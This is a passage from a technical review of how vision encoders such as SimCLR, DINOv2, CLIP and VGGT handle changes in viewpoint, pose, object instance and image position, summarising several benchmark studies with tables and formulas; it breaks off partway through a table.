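Training on two viewpoints also helped when the encoder was tested on a different dataset. After SimCLR was trained on MVImgNet, a linear probe reached 40.3% accuracy on ImageNet if the training pairs were copies of one frame and 42.4% if they showed two viewpoints. The gain is modest, but both encoders were trained on the same videos with the same augmentations.

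The bottom row of the table belongs to a method that also uses the movement between the two views. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = L\big(g(h_t), g(h_{t'})\big) + \lambda\, L\big(g^1(a), g^2(h_t, h_{t'})\big)$$

Here $h_t$ and $h_{t'}$ are the representations of the two views, $a$ describes the movement from one to the other, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $g$, $g^1$ and $g^2$ are small networks. The first term makes the two views' representations agree. The second requires the two representations together to match a learned description of the movement, so the encoder can't discard viewpoint completely. Aubret and colleagues give the example of a cup, which has a handle that distinguishes it from a bowl but is hidden when pointing away from the camera. An encoder that represents both views the same way may learn to ignore the handle.

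With the movement added, ImageNet accuracy rose further, to 44.3%. In a plot of chair representations, only this method placed two different chairs seen from the same angle closer together than one chair seen from two very different angles. However, some of its advantage depends on the rest of the design. On a tenth of MVImgNet, it beat training on ordinary viewpoint pairs by 4.8 points with small projection heads, but by only one point with the best heads tested. The method also requires information about how the camera or object moved, which the researchers calculated from camera positions or took from the simulation.

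Viewpoint invariance learned on training objects may not fully carry over to new ones. Aubret and colleagues measured the similarity between neighbouring views separately for the 2,085 toys used in training and the 1,489 held back for testing. The two values differed sharply for SimCLR trained on pairs of viewpoints. They suspect that the encoder overfits by partly learning which views belong to particular toys, which doesn't help with new toys.

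If so, more training objects should help. That could help explain why pairs with different poses gave a large benefit on 3DIEBench, which has more than 52,000 objects, but none for SimCLR Frames, which had about 2,600. But the objects in 3DIEBench also appear in many more orientations than toys on a turntable, and the grey toys showed a clear gain with only a few thousand models, so the number of objects can't be the whole explanation. None of these studies varied only the number of objects.

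Some recent multi-view training aims to teach an encoder 3D structure rather than invariance. *Learning 3D Representations for Spatial Intelligence from Unposed Multi-View Images* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder on several images of a scene without giving it the camera positions. The method hides parts of the images, and the network has to estimate those positions and rebuild the scene in 3D. Such an encoder needs to keep spatial information, as the third view recommends, so good results from it wouldn't show that training on real views makes an encoder more invariant.

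### How encoders of 2022 handled rendered objects

*The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of generalisation to new objects from this period. It used about seven million rendered images of 3D models from 54 categories, with 50 objects in each. The images varied in the object's pose, position and size, the background, and the colour of the light. Each property had a usual value, such as one standard pose, which dominated the training data as upright objects dominate ordinary photographs.

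Ibrahim and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of eleven existing encoders on images in which every property had its usual value, then tested it on new objects while changing one property at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points for pose, 26 for background, 23 for size, 6 for position and 2 for the colour of the light. They suggest that changes in pose, background and size do more harm because they are hard to imitate by altering the pixels of a flat picture. This agrees with the argument about training pairs, although supervised encoders had the same weaknesses in roughly the same order.

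Two comparisons in the study pair a self-supervised encoder with a supervised one of similar design. All four encoders were trained on the standard ImageNet collection. SimCLR lost 51.1 points when the pose changed, and a supervised ResNet-50 lost 42.3. iBOT lost 52.6, and a supervised vision transformer lost 44.5. The viewpoint gap of 2020 therefore reappears with different encoders, objects and measures. The differences of eight or nine points may still partly reflect the choice of test objects. Most of the appendix's accuracies for new objects in their usual setting are exact multiples of 1/54, which suggests one test object per category. If so, each object accounts for almost two points.

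The masked autoencoder has an unusually small pose gap, 13.8 points, because its probe had little accuracy to lose. The probe was right 21.1% of the time in the usual pose and 7.3% in changed poses, where guessing gives 1.9%. Measured above guessing, it lost about 71% of its accuracy, the same share as SimCLR and more than the 56% lost by the supervised ResNet-50. Fine-tuning confirms this explanation, since it raised the autoencoder's accuracy in the usual pose to 73.3% and its pose gap then grew to 50.5 points, about the average for all encoders.

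The same caution applies to the paper's broader claim that fine-tuning makes encoders less robust. The average pose gap widened from 42 to 50 points because accuracy rose more in the usual pose (from 72% to 83%) than in changed poses (from 30% to 33%).

Part of the loss in changed poses may come from the probes, which could have learned to rely on the usual pose. CLIP allows a partial check because it can classify an image without a probe, by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a chair". Its accuracy without a probe fell from 30.1% in the usual pose to 16.0% in others, so some of the loss occurs even without a narrowly trained probe. SimCLR and iBOT can't classify images this way, so the next experiment is more informative for them.

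### When only some objects vary

Ibrahim and colleagues then varied the classifier's training images. In the easiest version, every training object appeared with some unusual values. This steadily narrowed the gaps on new objects, but large gaps remained for pose and size even when half of each object's images varied.

In a harder version, some training objects appeared in many poses and the rest only in the usual one. The table gives the percent accuracy of a linear probe on new objects in changed poses. The first column of results is usual-pose accuracy minus the gap.

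| Encoder | No objects vary | 5% vary | 50% vary | 95% vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| SimCLR | 22.3 | 32.9 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| Supervised transformer | 35.2 | 39.1 | 60.1 | 65.4 |
| iBOT | 28.5 | 34.6 | 58.9 | 63.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 7.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

SimCLR starts almost 13 points behind the supervised ResNet-50. The gap shrinks to 1.5 points when 5% of the objects vary in pose, and SimCLR is ahead at 50%. iBOT also nearly catches up with the supervised transformer. The encoders stay frozen, so SimCLR's representations must already have contained the information needed to recognise new objects in new poses. A probe trained on only one pose could not learn which parts of the representation were reliable. Much of the self-supervised disadvantage in this study therefore comes from the representations being harder for a classifier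 to use, and a user could remove most of that disadvantage with a few objects photographed from many sides.

None of the encoders solved the problem, though. When half of the training objects varied in pose, SimCLR was 30 percentage points less accurate in changed poses than in the usual one. The gap shrank to 6 points when 95% varied, partly because accuracy in the usual pose, now rare in training, fell from 83% to 63%.

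Varying only a few training objects could even reduce accuracy. When no training images varied, unusual light lowered CLIP's accuracy by less than 3 points. When 5% of the objects appeared in varied light, its accuracy on new objects in unusual light dropped from about 70% to 40%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting. With 50 objects per category, 5% is two or three objects, and every training image with unusual light shows one of them. The probe can classify those images correctly by memorising these few objects, which doesn't help it with others.

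The hardest version varied half of the objects in 27 of the categories and none in the other 27. The paper reports an average gap of 50 points after fine-tuning between the varied categories and the others. The gap was 60 points for pose and about 50 for the colour of light, although changing the light had lowered fine-tuned encoders' scores by only 3 points when no category varied. Scores fell less for categories whose names were very close in meaning to that of a varied category. For most others, the degree of similarity made little difference.

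These gaps are too large to come only from a failure to transfer. A property that did almost no harm before became very harmful once it varied in half of the categories. The varied property may have become a clue to the label. If chairs and lamps appear in blue light during training but tables never do, a classifier learns that anything in blue light is probably not a table. An encoder that was fully invariant to the light would prevent this, because the classifier would have no information about the light. But fine-tuning changes the encoder too, and can make it sensitive to the light again.

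Varying one property usually helped somewhat with the others, but pose benefited least from this. When all five varied together, pose benefited most.

### From one category to another

Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied transfer between categories in a simpler setting in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They deliberately varied the class sizes, from 4,828 images in the largest to five in the smallest. They altered each image once, rotating the characters in one version of the dataset, changing the background brightness in another, and making the strokes thicker or thinner in a third. Since each alteration works the same way for every character, a network could in principle learn it from the large classes and apply it to the small ones.

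They measured how much a classifier's output changes when the image does:

$$\mathrm{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right]$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the classifier's class probabilities for image $x$, $x'$ is an altered version of $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities for the two images differ. A score of 0 means full invariance.

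For all three alterations, the classifier was less invariant on characters from smaller classes. Showing the small classes more often during training reduced this difference but did not remove it. Zhou and colleagues also gave every class the same number of original characters and varied only how many altered versions were used in training. The pattern remained, so a class's invariance depends mainly on how much variation there is in its training examples.

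As a remedy, they trained an image generator on the whole dataset, without class labels, to imitate the alterations, and used it to produce more varied images of the small classes. On the characters with altered backgrounds, average accuracy over the classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0%. With the same classifier training, it rose from 64.5% to 75.2% on German traffic signs, where the generator had learned to change lighting and backgrounds. The method didn't improve accuracy on iNaturalist, a large collection of animal and plant photographs. Turning a chair to reveal its back would be harder for a generator to learn than rotation, which Zhou and colleagues didn't attempt because they knew of no case in which a generator of this kind had learned it.

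*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports a more hopeful result for two-dimensional transformations. It used artificial images whose objects were shifted, scaled or otherwise altered. Performance on new classes depended strongly on whether the network had learned the invariances the new task required, and much less on the number of training images, the network's design or the similarity between the old and new classes. An invariance can therefore carry over to unfamiliar classes. This result may differ from those of the other studies because the alterations were applied to all the training classes.

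Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, offer a theory of when transfer fails. They compare a network to a child who can turn toys in every direction but sees heavy furniture from only a few sides. In their main experiment, a network trains on handwritten digits rotated in equal steps around the circle. Nine of the digits appear at every angle, but the tenth, say the 5, never appears upright. The network is then tested on upright 5s.

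With eight angles spaced 45 degrees apart, a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did far worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. With many more angles, all three succeeded.

The theory treats a very wide network as a method that predicts an image's label from its similarity to each training image. If the images are rotated in equal steps, the similarity between two rotations of a digit depends only on the angle between them, which makes the error much easier to calculate. An upright 5 resembles slightly tilted 5s, but it also resembles other upright digits. The network classifies it correctly if the tilted 5s are similar enough and the other digits different enough. Training on the other nine digits through a full rotation does not give the network a general rule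 about rotation that it could apply to the 5. Dinh and Deny's operator supplies such a rule.

Zhou and colleagues and Perin and Deny trained their networks on labels, and the 2022 rendering study trained or fine-tuned its classifiers on them. A contrastive encoder never learns which categories exist, so it can't use an unusual pose as a clue to a label. It could still fail in the way the theory describes, because it also learns from similarities between images. If it does, training on pairs that show cups from every side would do little for a chair photographed from the floor. The encoder would need views of chairs, or of things shaped much like chairs, from only slightly higher up.

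## How much larger models and datasets have narrowed the viewpoint gap

Most comparisons of large and small encoders change several things at once. Purushwalkam and Gupta compared MoCo v2 trained on a tenth of ImageNet with MoCo v2 trained on all of it, so almost only the number of photographs differed. The table shows invariance scores for the ten best units per class. The last column gives the share of the gap between the encoder trained on less data and the supervised network that the extra photographs closed.

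| What changes | MoCo v2, a tenth | MoCo v2, all | Supervised, all | Deficit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 80.4 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 52% |
| Direction of light | 81.9 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 66% |
| Category instance | 46.2 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 82% |
| Instance and viewpoint | 48.5 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 87% |
| Occlusion | 84.0 | 84.2 | 80.9 | no deficit |

An encoder can apparently learn to tolerate occlusion from a modest dataset, but tolerating new viewpoints and new chairs depends on what the dataset contains. A tenth of ImageNet has about 128 photographs per category instead of 1,280, so it includes fewer of the intermediate views and designs that the argument from scale relies on.

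The training objective alone can't explain these results, because instance discrimination treats two different chairs as negatives in both runs, yet the instance scores differ by 16 points. The objective may still contribute, though. When trained on all of ImageNet, MoCo v2 and the supervised network saw the same photographs, so the remaining 4.4-point gap on viewpoint must come from how they were trained, unless it is due to chance.

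The percentages in the last column probably overstate the benefit of the extra data. With the best 25 units instead of ten, the share removed falls to 38% for viewpoint and 74% for category instance. The supervised network was also trained on all of ImageNet in both comparisons. One trained on only a tenth would presumably have scored lower too, so the gap between the two methods at equal data may not have narrowed at all. The paper also doesn't report whether both MoCo v2 encoders trained for the same number of steps.

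If the viewpoint deficit halved with every tenfold increase in data, it would be about one point for DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, and about half a point for DINOv3, which was trained on 1.7 billion. Two training runs are too few to establish such a trend, and the studies of newer encoders use different tests.

### Labelling objects from new angles

The December 2025 study that sorts MVImgNet frames by camera angle, *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, compares seven frozen encoders. It covers 15 kinds of object, including sofas, sinks, toy cats and durians, and uses one frame of each object at each of seven angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The test works as follows:

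1. The encoder processes photographs from certain reference angles. The program stores the representations of their patches in a memory, each with a label for one of the 15 categories or for the background.
2. For each patch of a photograph from a new angle, the program finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels, giving closer matches more weight.
3. The program compares the resulting outline of the object with a reference outline. The score is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one of them.

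For example, if two outlines of 100 pixels each share 80 pixels, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. The study averages this score over the 15 categories and the background.

The memory holds views from 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees at the easy level; 0, 45 and 90 at the medium level; 0 and 90 at the hard level; and only 0 at the extreme level. At the easy level, the test views lie between the stored ones. Among the encoders, SigLIP 2 and TIPS learn from images with text, and C-RADIOv2 learns to reproduce the outputs of several other encoders.

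| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Fall from easy to extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.773 | 4.4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 4.6% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.734 | 0.701 | 7.2% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.748 | 0.686 | 12.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.551 | 0.530 | 0.481 | 14.7% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.592 | 0.506 | 22.5% |
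| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.462 | 30.7% |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 lose less than 5% of their score even when the memory contains only one view of each object. Scores hardly change between the easy and medium levels, which makes sense because every test view at both levels is 15 degrees from the nearest reference view. That distance starts to increase at the hard level.

With only the 0-degree views in memory, scores fell most steeply at small angles and then levelled off. Every encoder had its largest drop between 15 and 30 degrees, from about 2% of the 0-degree score for DINOv3 to more than 11% for TIPS. This doesn't fit well with the idea that crops prepare an encoder for moderate turns but not for large ones, which would predict a small loss at first and a larger one later. Perhaps some patches match only while they look almost the same, and the matches that remain after a 30-degree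 turn rely on colours and textures that also persist through a 90-degree turn.

The small drops need to be interpreted with caution, because the same objects appear in both the memory and the test. A patch of a durian can match another patch of the same durian, and a background patch can match the curtains behind it, so the study doesn't test whether tolerance of new viewpoints carries over to new objects. The labels are also coarse, so a patch of one toy cat gets the right label even if it matches a different toy cat.

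Counting the background has a smaller effect. All the encoders label it almost perfectly from every angle, which raises the averages and makes each drop look about a sixteenth smaller than it is for the objects alone. Scores also vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. DINOv3 was the only encoder that did well on sinks, but at the extreme level it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands, whose thin parts are hard to outline. Scores for beds were low partly because many of the reference outlines were wrong.

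The harder levels also have fewer reference photographs to match against, which could explain some of the loss. Enlarging the memory from 320,000 to 1,024,000 patches raised the average score by 0.043 at the easy level and by 0.025 at the extreme level, where DINOv3 gained only 0.005. More patches from the same angle evidently can't replace views from other angles.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

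Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 image classifiers on rendered objects. Accuracy was 29.5% lower on average for unusual orientations than for upright ones. Networks with very large training sets generally did much better than the rest, and the best network, trained on 300 million photographs, lost only 14.5%. All 38 networks did even worse when the objects also changed in size.

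*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and networks on the same pictures of 51 objects, rendered without a background, both upright and in unusual poses. For each picture, the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further visual processing. Everyone then repeated the task without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

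| Viewer | Upright (%) | Unusual pose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people recognised the objects equally well in any pose. After 40 milliseconds of viewing, their accuracy in unusual poses was close to that of the image classifiers. The extra time accounted for the improvement, although they had also seen each picture briefly before the untimed test.

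Hurried people and networks had similar accuracy, but the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, while people failed on different ones. All five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matchsticks, but most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds. People had trouble with a jellyfish whose outline could have been a lampshade, but the networks identified it correctly, probably from the pattern on its surface.

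The choice of pictures put the networks at some disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to find the poses, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 pictures in unusual poses. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those 45 pictures and 80.0% on the other 51. People were almost perfect on both sets, so the selection explains only part of the gap.

Ollikka and colleagues concluded that, apart from Gemini's success, training set size, network design and training objective made little difference. One of the five classifiers had trained on 3.6 billion images and still reached only 70.1% in unusual poses. But Ollikka and colleagues had picked the five from the most robust networks in Abbas and Deny's earlier study, so comparing them can't show much about what made them better than the rest. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Abbas and Deny's finding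 that very large datasets help.

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini already matched people on this task, but its result does not explain why. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that a model that reads both names can use them to reconsider the picture, as a person can, or that Gemini's training data were different. All five image classifiers had received further training on ImageNet labels, so their scores are weak evidence about frozen self-supervised encoders.

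### Telling similar objects apart

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, tested frozen encoders on a task that needs no category names. Each trial in their benchmark, MOCHI, has three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, often a very similar one. The objects range from familiar things, such as chairs and lamps, to abstract shapes generated by a program. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials on about 2,000 sets of pictures.

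To score an encoder, Bonnen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the differences between its representations of two pictures to decide whether both showed the same object. They rescaled all results so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. People averaged 78%, and the best encoder, the largest DINOv2 model, reached 44%. Since the encoders always chose from three pictures, 44% means choosing correctly in about 63% of trials.

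On MOCHI, DINOv2 was nearly as accurate as people on animals, aeroplanes and objects that looked very different from each other, but it fell to chance on some sets of similar objects that people could still tell apart. This is consistent with its small drops in accuracy on MVImgNet, where a model only has to recognise a toy cat as a toy cat. On MOCHI, it would have to tell one toy cat from another when seen from a different angle. An encoder can therefore be fairly robust to viewpoint when naming a category and still be poor at recognising an individual object from different views.

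People also took longer over the trials on which DINOv2 did badly, whereas an encoder does the same amount of computation for every picture of a given size, however hard the comparison. Earlier work cited by Bonnen and colleagues found that when people see such pictures for less than 100 milliseconds, they are only about as accurate as vision models. Given longer, people move their eyes from one informative part of the object to another. Bonnen and colleagues recorded these movements for some of the pictures and found that different people looked at much the same places. The regions to which DINOv2 gave most weight predicted those places no better than chance.

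### What size, data and objective each explain

MOCHI gives the best evidence on model size because it compares small and large encoders from three families, whose largest versions are DINOv2-Giant, CLIP-Huge and MAE-Huge.

| Family | Base (%) | Large (%) | Largest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 33 | 40 | 44 |
| CLIP | 23 | 28 | 33 |
| Masked autoencoder | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Increasing model size helped DINOv2 and CLIP, but the masked autoencoder stayed at chance. DINOv2's score rose by 11 points with about 13 times as many weights. At that rate, matching the human score would take a further increase of more than a thousandfold. But this rate may understate the benefit of size, because Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate the largest one, which probably made them better than they would otherwise be.

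The MVImgNet study compared base-size versions of DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, each trained on far more images than the one before. From the easy to the extreme level, performance fell by 12.3% for DINO but only 4.6% for DINOv2. The drop was almost the same for DINOv3 as for DINOv2, although DINOv3 scored higher at every level. If the additional data caused these changes, it made the encoders more stable across viewpoints up to a point and then improved them in other ways.

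But the training methods changed along with the data. DINOv2's iBOT loss and DINOv3's extra loss term both act on patches, which are what this test compares. The base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders also learned from much larger networks, so comparing encoders of the same size doesn't remove the influence of size. The 2020 MoCo v2 comparison is still the cleaner evidence that data matter, though it used far fewer images.

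The MVImgNet study gives much of the credit to self-supervised training because the DINO models did better than encoders that learned from text or mixed sources, but CLIP's results don't fit this explanation. CLIP learned from captions, yet it beat DINO at the extreme level and lost a smaller share of its score. SigLIP 2 also learned from text, and its developers advertised better patch representations, but its overlap was about 0.2 lower than CLIP's at every level. Encoders that learn from text therefore differ from one another at least as much as CLIP differs from the DINO family.

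Some of these differences may come from how the encoders were tested. The study ran every encoder on images of about 512 pixels a side, which is the usual input size for SigLIP 2 but more than twice the usual size for CLIP, DINO and DINOv3. It also tested the representations without any further training that might have made category information easier to use. SigLIP 2's low score at the easy level suggests that its patches are poorly suited to this kind of matching even when the viewpoint hardly changes.

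The same doubt applies to the masked autoencoder on MOCHI. It did far worse than DINOv2 at equal size. The training objective may explain the gap, but the masked autoencoder had also trained on far fewer images and had not received the fine-tuning that such models usually need. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may favour DINOv2.

### A model that looks at several views together

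A much larger change in training has closed the gap on MOCHI. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a model with about a billion weights that takes in several pictures of a scene at once. It learns to predict the camera's position for each picture and its distance from each visible point.

VGGT also outputs a confidence $c$ for each pixel's depth. If $e$ is the size of the error in that depth, the main part of the loss for one pixel is

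$$c\,e - \alpha \log c$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term punishes confident mistakes, and the second rewards confidence. For a given error, the loss is lowest at $c = \alpha/e$, so the model does best if it is confident where it expects small errors. Two views of one chair help the model work out the chair's shape, whereas a view of a different chair doesn't fit. Bonnen and colleagues therefore ran VGGT on each pair from a set of three pictures and chose as the odd one out the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence. They trained nothing on the benchmark.

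On the same scale as before, VGGT scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5% in the 2026 study, which compared its representations by cosine similarity alone, without a trained classifier. The same encoder had reached 40% in 2024, so the scoring method matters, but both figures are far below VGGT's. Size can't explain VGGT's lead either, because the largest DINOv2 model has about as many weights as VGGT and reached only about half the human score by cosine similarity.

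VGGT's results also resemble people's in finer detail. People were right on 63.0% of the trials where the model was least confident and 92.5% of those where it was most confident. They also took about a second longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its last layers than on those it solved in its first layers. As Bonnen and colleagues point out, these patterns may mean only that the same trials are hard for both.

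This result is a success for training on real changes of viewpoint, although VGGT learns how two views of a chair relate in space rather than learning to give them the same representation. That is closer to the proposal that encoders should keep viewpoint information. Its training also uses measured depths and camera positions, which ordinary photographs lack. Bonnen and colleagues conclude that multi-view learning is sufficient for human-level performance, yet three other multi-view models they tested, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, fell short of it. Something else about VGGT must matter too, such as its design, size or training data.

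According to Bonnen and colleagues, VGGT's first stage is a frozen DINOv2-Large encoder, and the layers that compare the pictures receive only its output. If so, DINOv2's patch representations must already contain enough detail to match objects across viewpoints as well as people do. Comparing a single summary of each picture fails to use that detail, much as a linear probe trained on one pose failed to use what SimCLR had learned about rendered objects.

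## Object position: what cropping teaches and what it leaves out

Position should be easier for an encoder to ignore than viewpoint or category instance. In the last of the four chair photographs, the wooden chair is in the bottom left corner instead of the middle. Ordinary training produces changes like this because two random crops of one photograph usually show the chair in different places. The change in position doesn't reveal a hidden side of the chair, as a change of viewpoint can, or introduce a different chair, as a change of instance does.

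The design of convolutional networks should help too. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, so a filter that responds to a chair leg responds equally strongly wherever the leg is. If the chair moves, the pattern of responses moves with it, a property called shift equivariance. ResNet-50 then averages the responses over the frame, which should remove information about the chair's location.

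The rendered objects seem to confirm this, since moving them within the frame lowered the accuracy of linear probes by only about 6 points. Yet a well-chosen one-pixel shift changed the closest match for roughly 40% of the photographs that Shifman and Weiss tested. Both results can be right, because probe accuracy can change little even when many images' closest matches change. Neither cropping nor convolution guarantees invariance to position.

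### How location gets into the representation

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it, often by keeping only every second value. Suppose a filter gives the responses 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 along a row, and the network keeps the first, third and fifth. The result is 0, 8, 0. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, and the network keeps 0, 0, 0, so the feature is lost.

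Engineers call this aliasing, and the standard remedy is to blur before discarding values. If each response spreads a quarter of its value to each side, the network keeps 0, 4, 0 before the shift and 0, 2, 2 after it. The total is 4 both times, so an average over the frame no longer changes. But blurring removes fine detail, and the non-linear steps between layers can reintroduce aliasing.

Vision transformers shrink the image in a single step by cutting it into patches. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and only a shift by a whole patch width moves them intact to the next patch. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide. When Shifman and Weiss slid photographs across the frame one pixel at a time, the probability that DINOv2 gave the correct label visibly oscillated, which they attribute to the patches.

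Image borders also reveal location to convolutional networks, which usually surround the image with zeros, so a filter at the edge receives input that never occurs in the middle. Transformers need an explicit position signal, because their attention layers would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. Many add a learned code for each location, called a position embedding, to the patch's representation. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) points out that codes based only on the distance between patches avoid this absolute label, but the contents of each patch can still change when the image shifts.

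The photographs are a further source of bias, because people tend to put their subject in the middle. Cropping only partly corrects for this. Suppose a centred chair fills a fraction $w$ of a photograph's width. The widest crop that has the whole chair at its left edge covers $(1+w)/2$ of the photograph's width. Once the program has enlarged this crop to fill the frame, the chair fills

$$\frac{2w}{1+w}$$

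of the width. A chair that filled 20% of the photograph therefore fills at least 33% of any crop in which it touches the left or right edge. Cropping can move a centred object to the side only by making it larger, so it never turns such a photograph into one of a small chair in a corner. It also moves the chair and its surroundings together, whereas a real chair can move across a room.

### What a one-pixel shift changes

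Shifman and Weiss resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and gave the network a 224 × 224 window from it. Moving the window by one pixel simulates a very slight turn of the camera. They tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose main object stays fully visible in every window.

Let $f(I)$ be the output for image $I$, and $T(I,\Delta)$ the image after a shift $\Delta$. *Consistency* is the probability that a random permitted shift leaves the output unchanged:

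$$\mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\}\right]$$

*Adversarial robustness* is the share of images whose output survives every permitted shift, including the one an adversary would choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\min_{\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(I) = f(T(I,\Delta))\}\right]$$

They applied both measures to the class label an image receives and to its nearest neighbour, which is the photograph with the most similar representation among about 1,300 others of the same category. The table gives results for one-pixel shifts, in percent. ConvNeXt-L is a large, modern convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels.

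| Network | Class consistency | Class robustness | Neighbour consistency | Neighbour robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, supervised | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

Out of every 1,000 photographs, DINOv2 keeps the same neighbour for 624 whichever way the window moves, and loses it for the other 376 in at least one shift. A random shift changes the neighbour for only 152. If the window can move to any of the eight adjacent positions, each of the 376 loses its neighbour in about three of them on average. An adversary can always choose one of those three, but a random shift usually misses them. If failures were spread evenly over all photographs, only about 27% ($0.848^8$) would keep their neighbour through all eight shifts, rather than the observed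 62%, so the failures must be concentrated in some photographs.

The same random shift changes the label of only 24 photographs. A label changes only when the representation crosses a boundary between categories, whereas the nearest neighbour can change among 1,300 photographs of the same kind of object. Suppose the two closest matches to a chair have similarities of 0.812 and 0.811. A shift that changes them by 0.001 in opposite directions swaps their order, although nothing important about the representation has changed.

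Shifman and Weiss describe the changes in representation as significant, but a new neighbour shows only that the candidates' order changed, not how far the representation moved. The result also depends on the photographs. On Places365, a collection of scenes, DINOv2's neighbour robustness was 74.9%. The finding matters most for programs that rely on the exact match, such as near-duplicate search.

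Accuracy on rendered objects is closer to the class measures. It counts correct labels, averages over positions and lets gains offset losses, so neighbours can change often while accuracy falls only slightly. The training loss also helps explain the pattern, because it does little to remove the remaining difference between two crops once they clearly match.

These results give little evidence that scale solves the problem. ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more robust than DINOv2 on both outputs and much more robust than OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images. A plain vision transformer trained on ImageNet had a neighbour robustness of only 37.2%, so DINOv2's training may have made up for some weaknesses of its design. But the networks differ in too many ways to separate the effects of design, data and training.

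### Cyclic and realistic shifts

Some networks are mathematically guaranteed to give the same output when an image is shifted, but usually only if the shift is cyclic, meaning that pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. A cyclic shift keeps every pixel and adds no new ones. If the network also treats opposite edges of the image as joined, and samples the image in a way that follows the shift, the final average stays exactly the same.

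When a real camera turns, one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new one enters. This is equivalent to a cyclic shift followed by overwriting the column that wrapped around. The proof covers the shift but not the overwriting, which changes the image itself. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a convolutional network that is unaffected by cyclic shifts. Adversarially chosen, realistic one-pixel shifts still changed its nearest neighbour for 10.2% of photographs. Since the cyclic step has no effect on AFC, the new pixels must have caused all of these changes, although they make up less than 1% of the image. The figure for DINOv2 was 37.6%, which suggests that sampling causes much of the sensitivity in ordinary networks, though AFC differs from DINOv2 in other ways.

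A guarantee may also hold only for whole-pixel shifts. Michaeli and Soudry compared three versions of the transformer XCiT-Small, all trained on ImageNet labels. The first was the standard version. The second used adaptive sampling, which selects the pixels to keep based on the image's content, so the selection moves with the image. The third, their own alias-free version, keeps XCiT's type of attention, which already preserves shifts, but filters out fine detail before each reduction in size and changes the normalisation and non-linear steps that would otherwise break the symmetry. The last two columns give the share of images that each version classified correctly under the worst cyclic shift in a fixed set.

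| Version | Accuracy (%) | Consistency, whole pixels (%) | Consistency, half pixels (%) | Worst case, whole pixels (%) | Worst case, half pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
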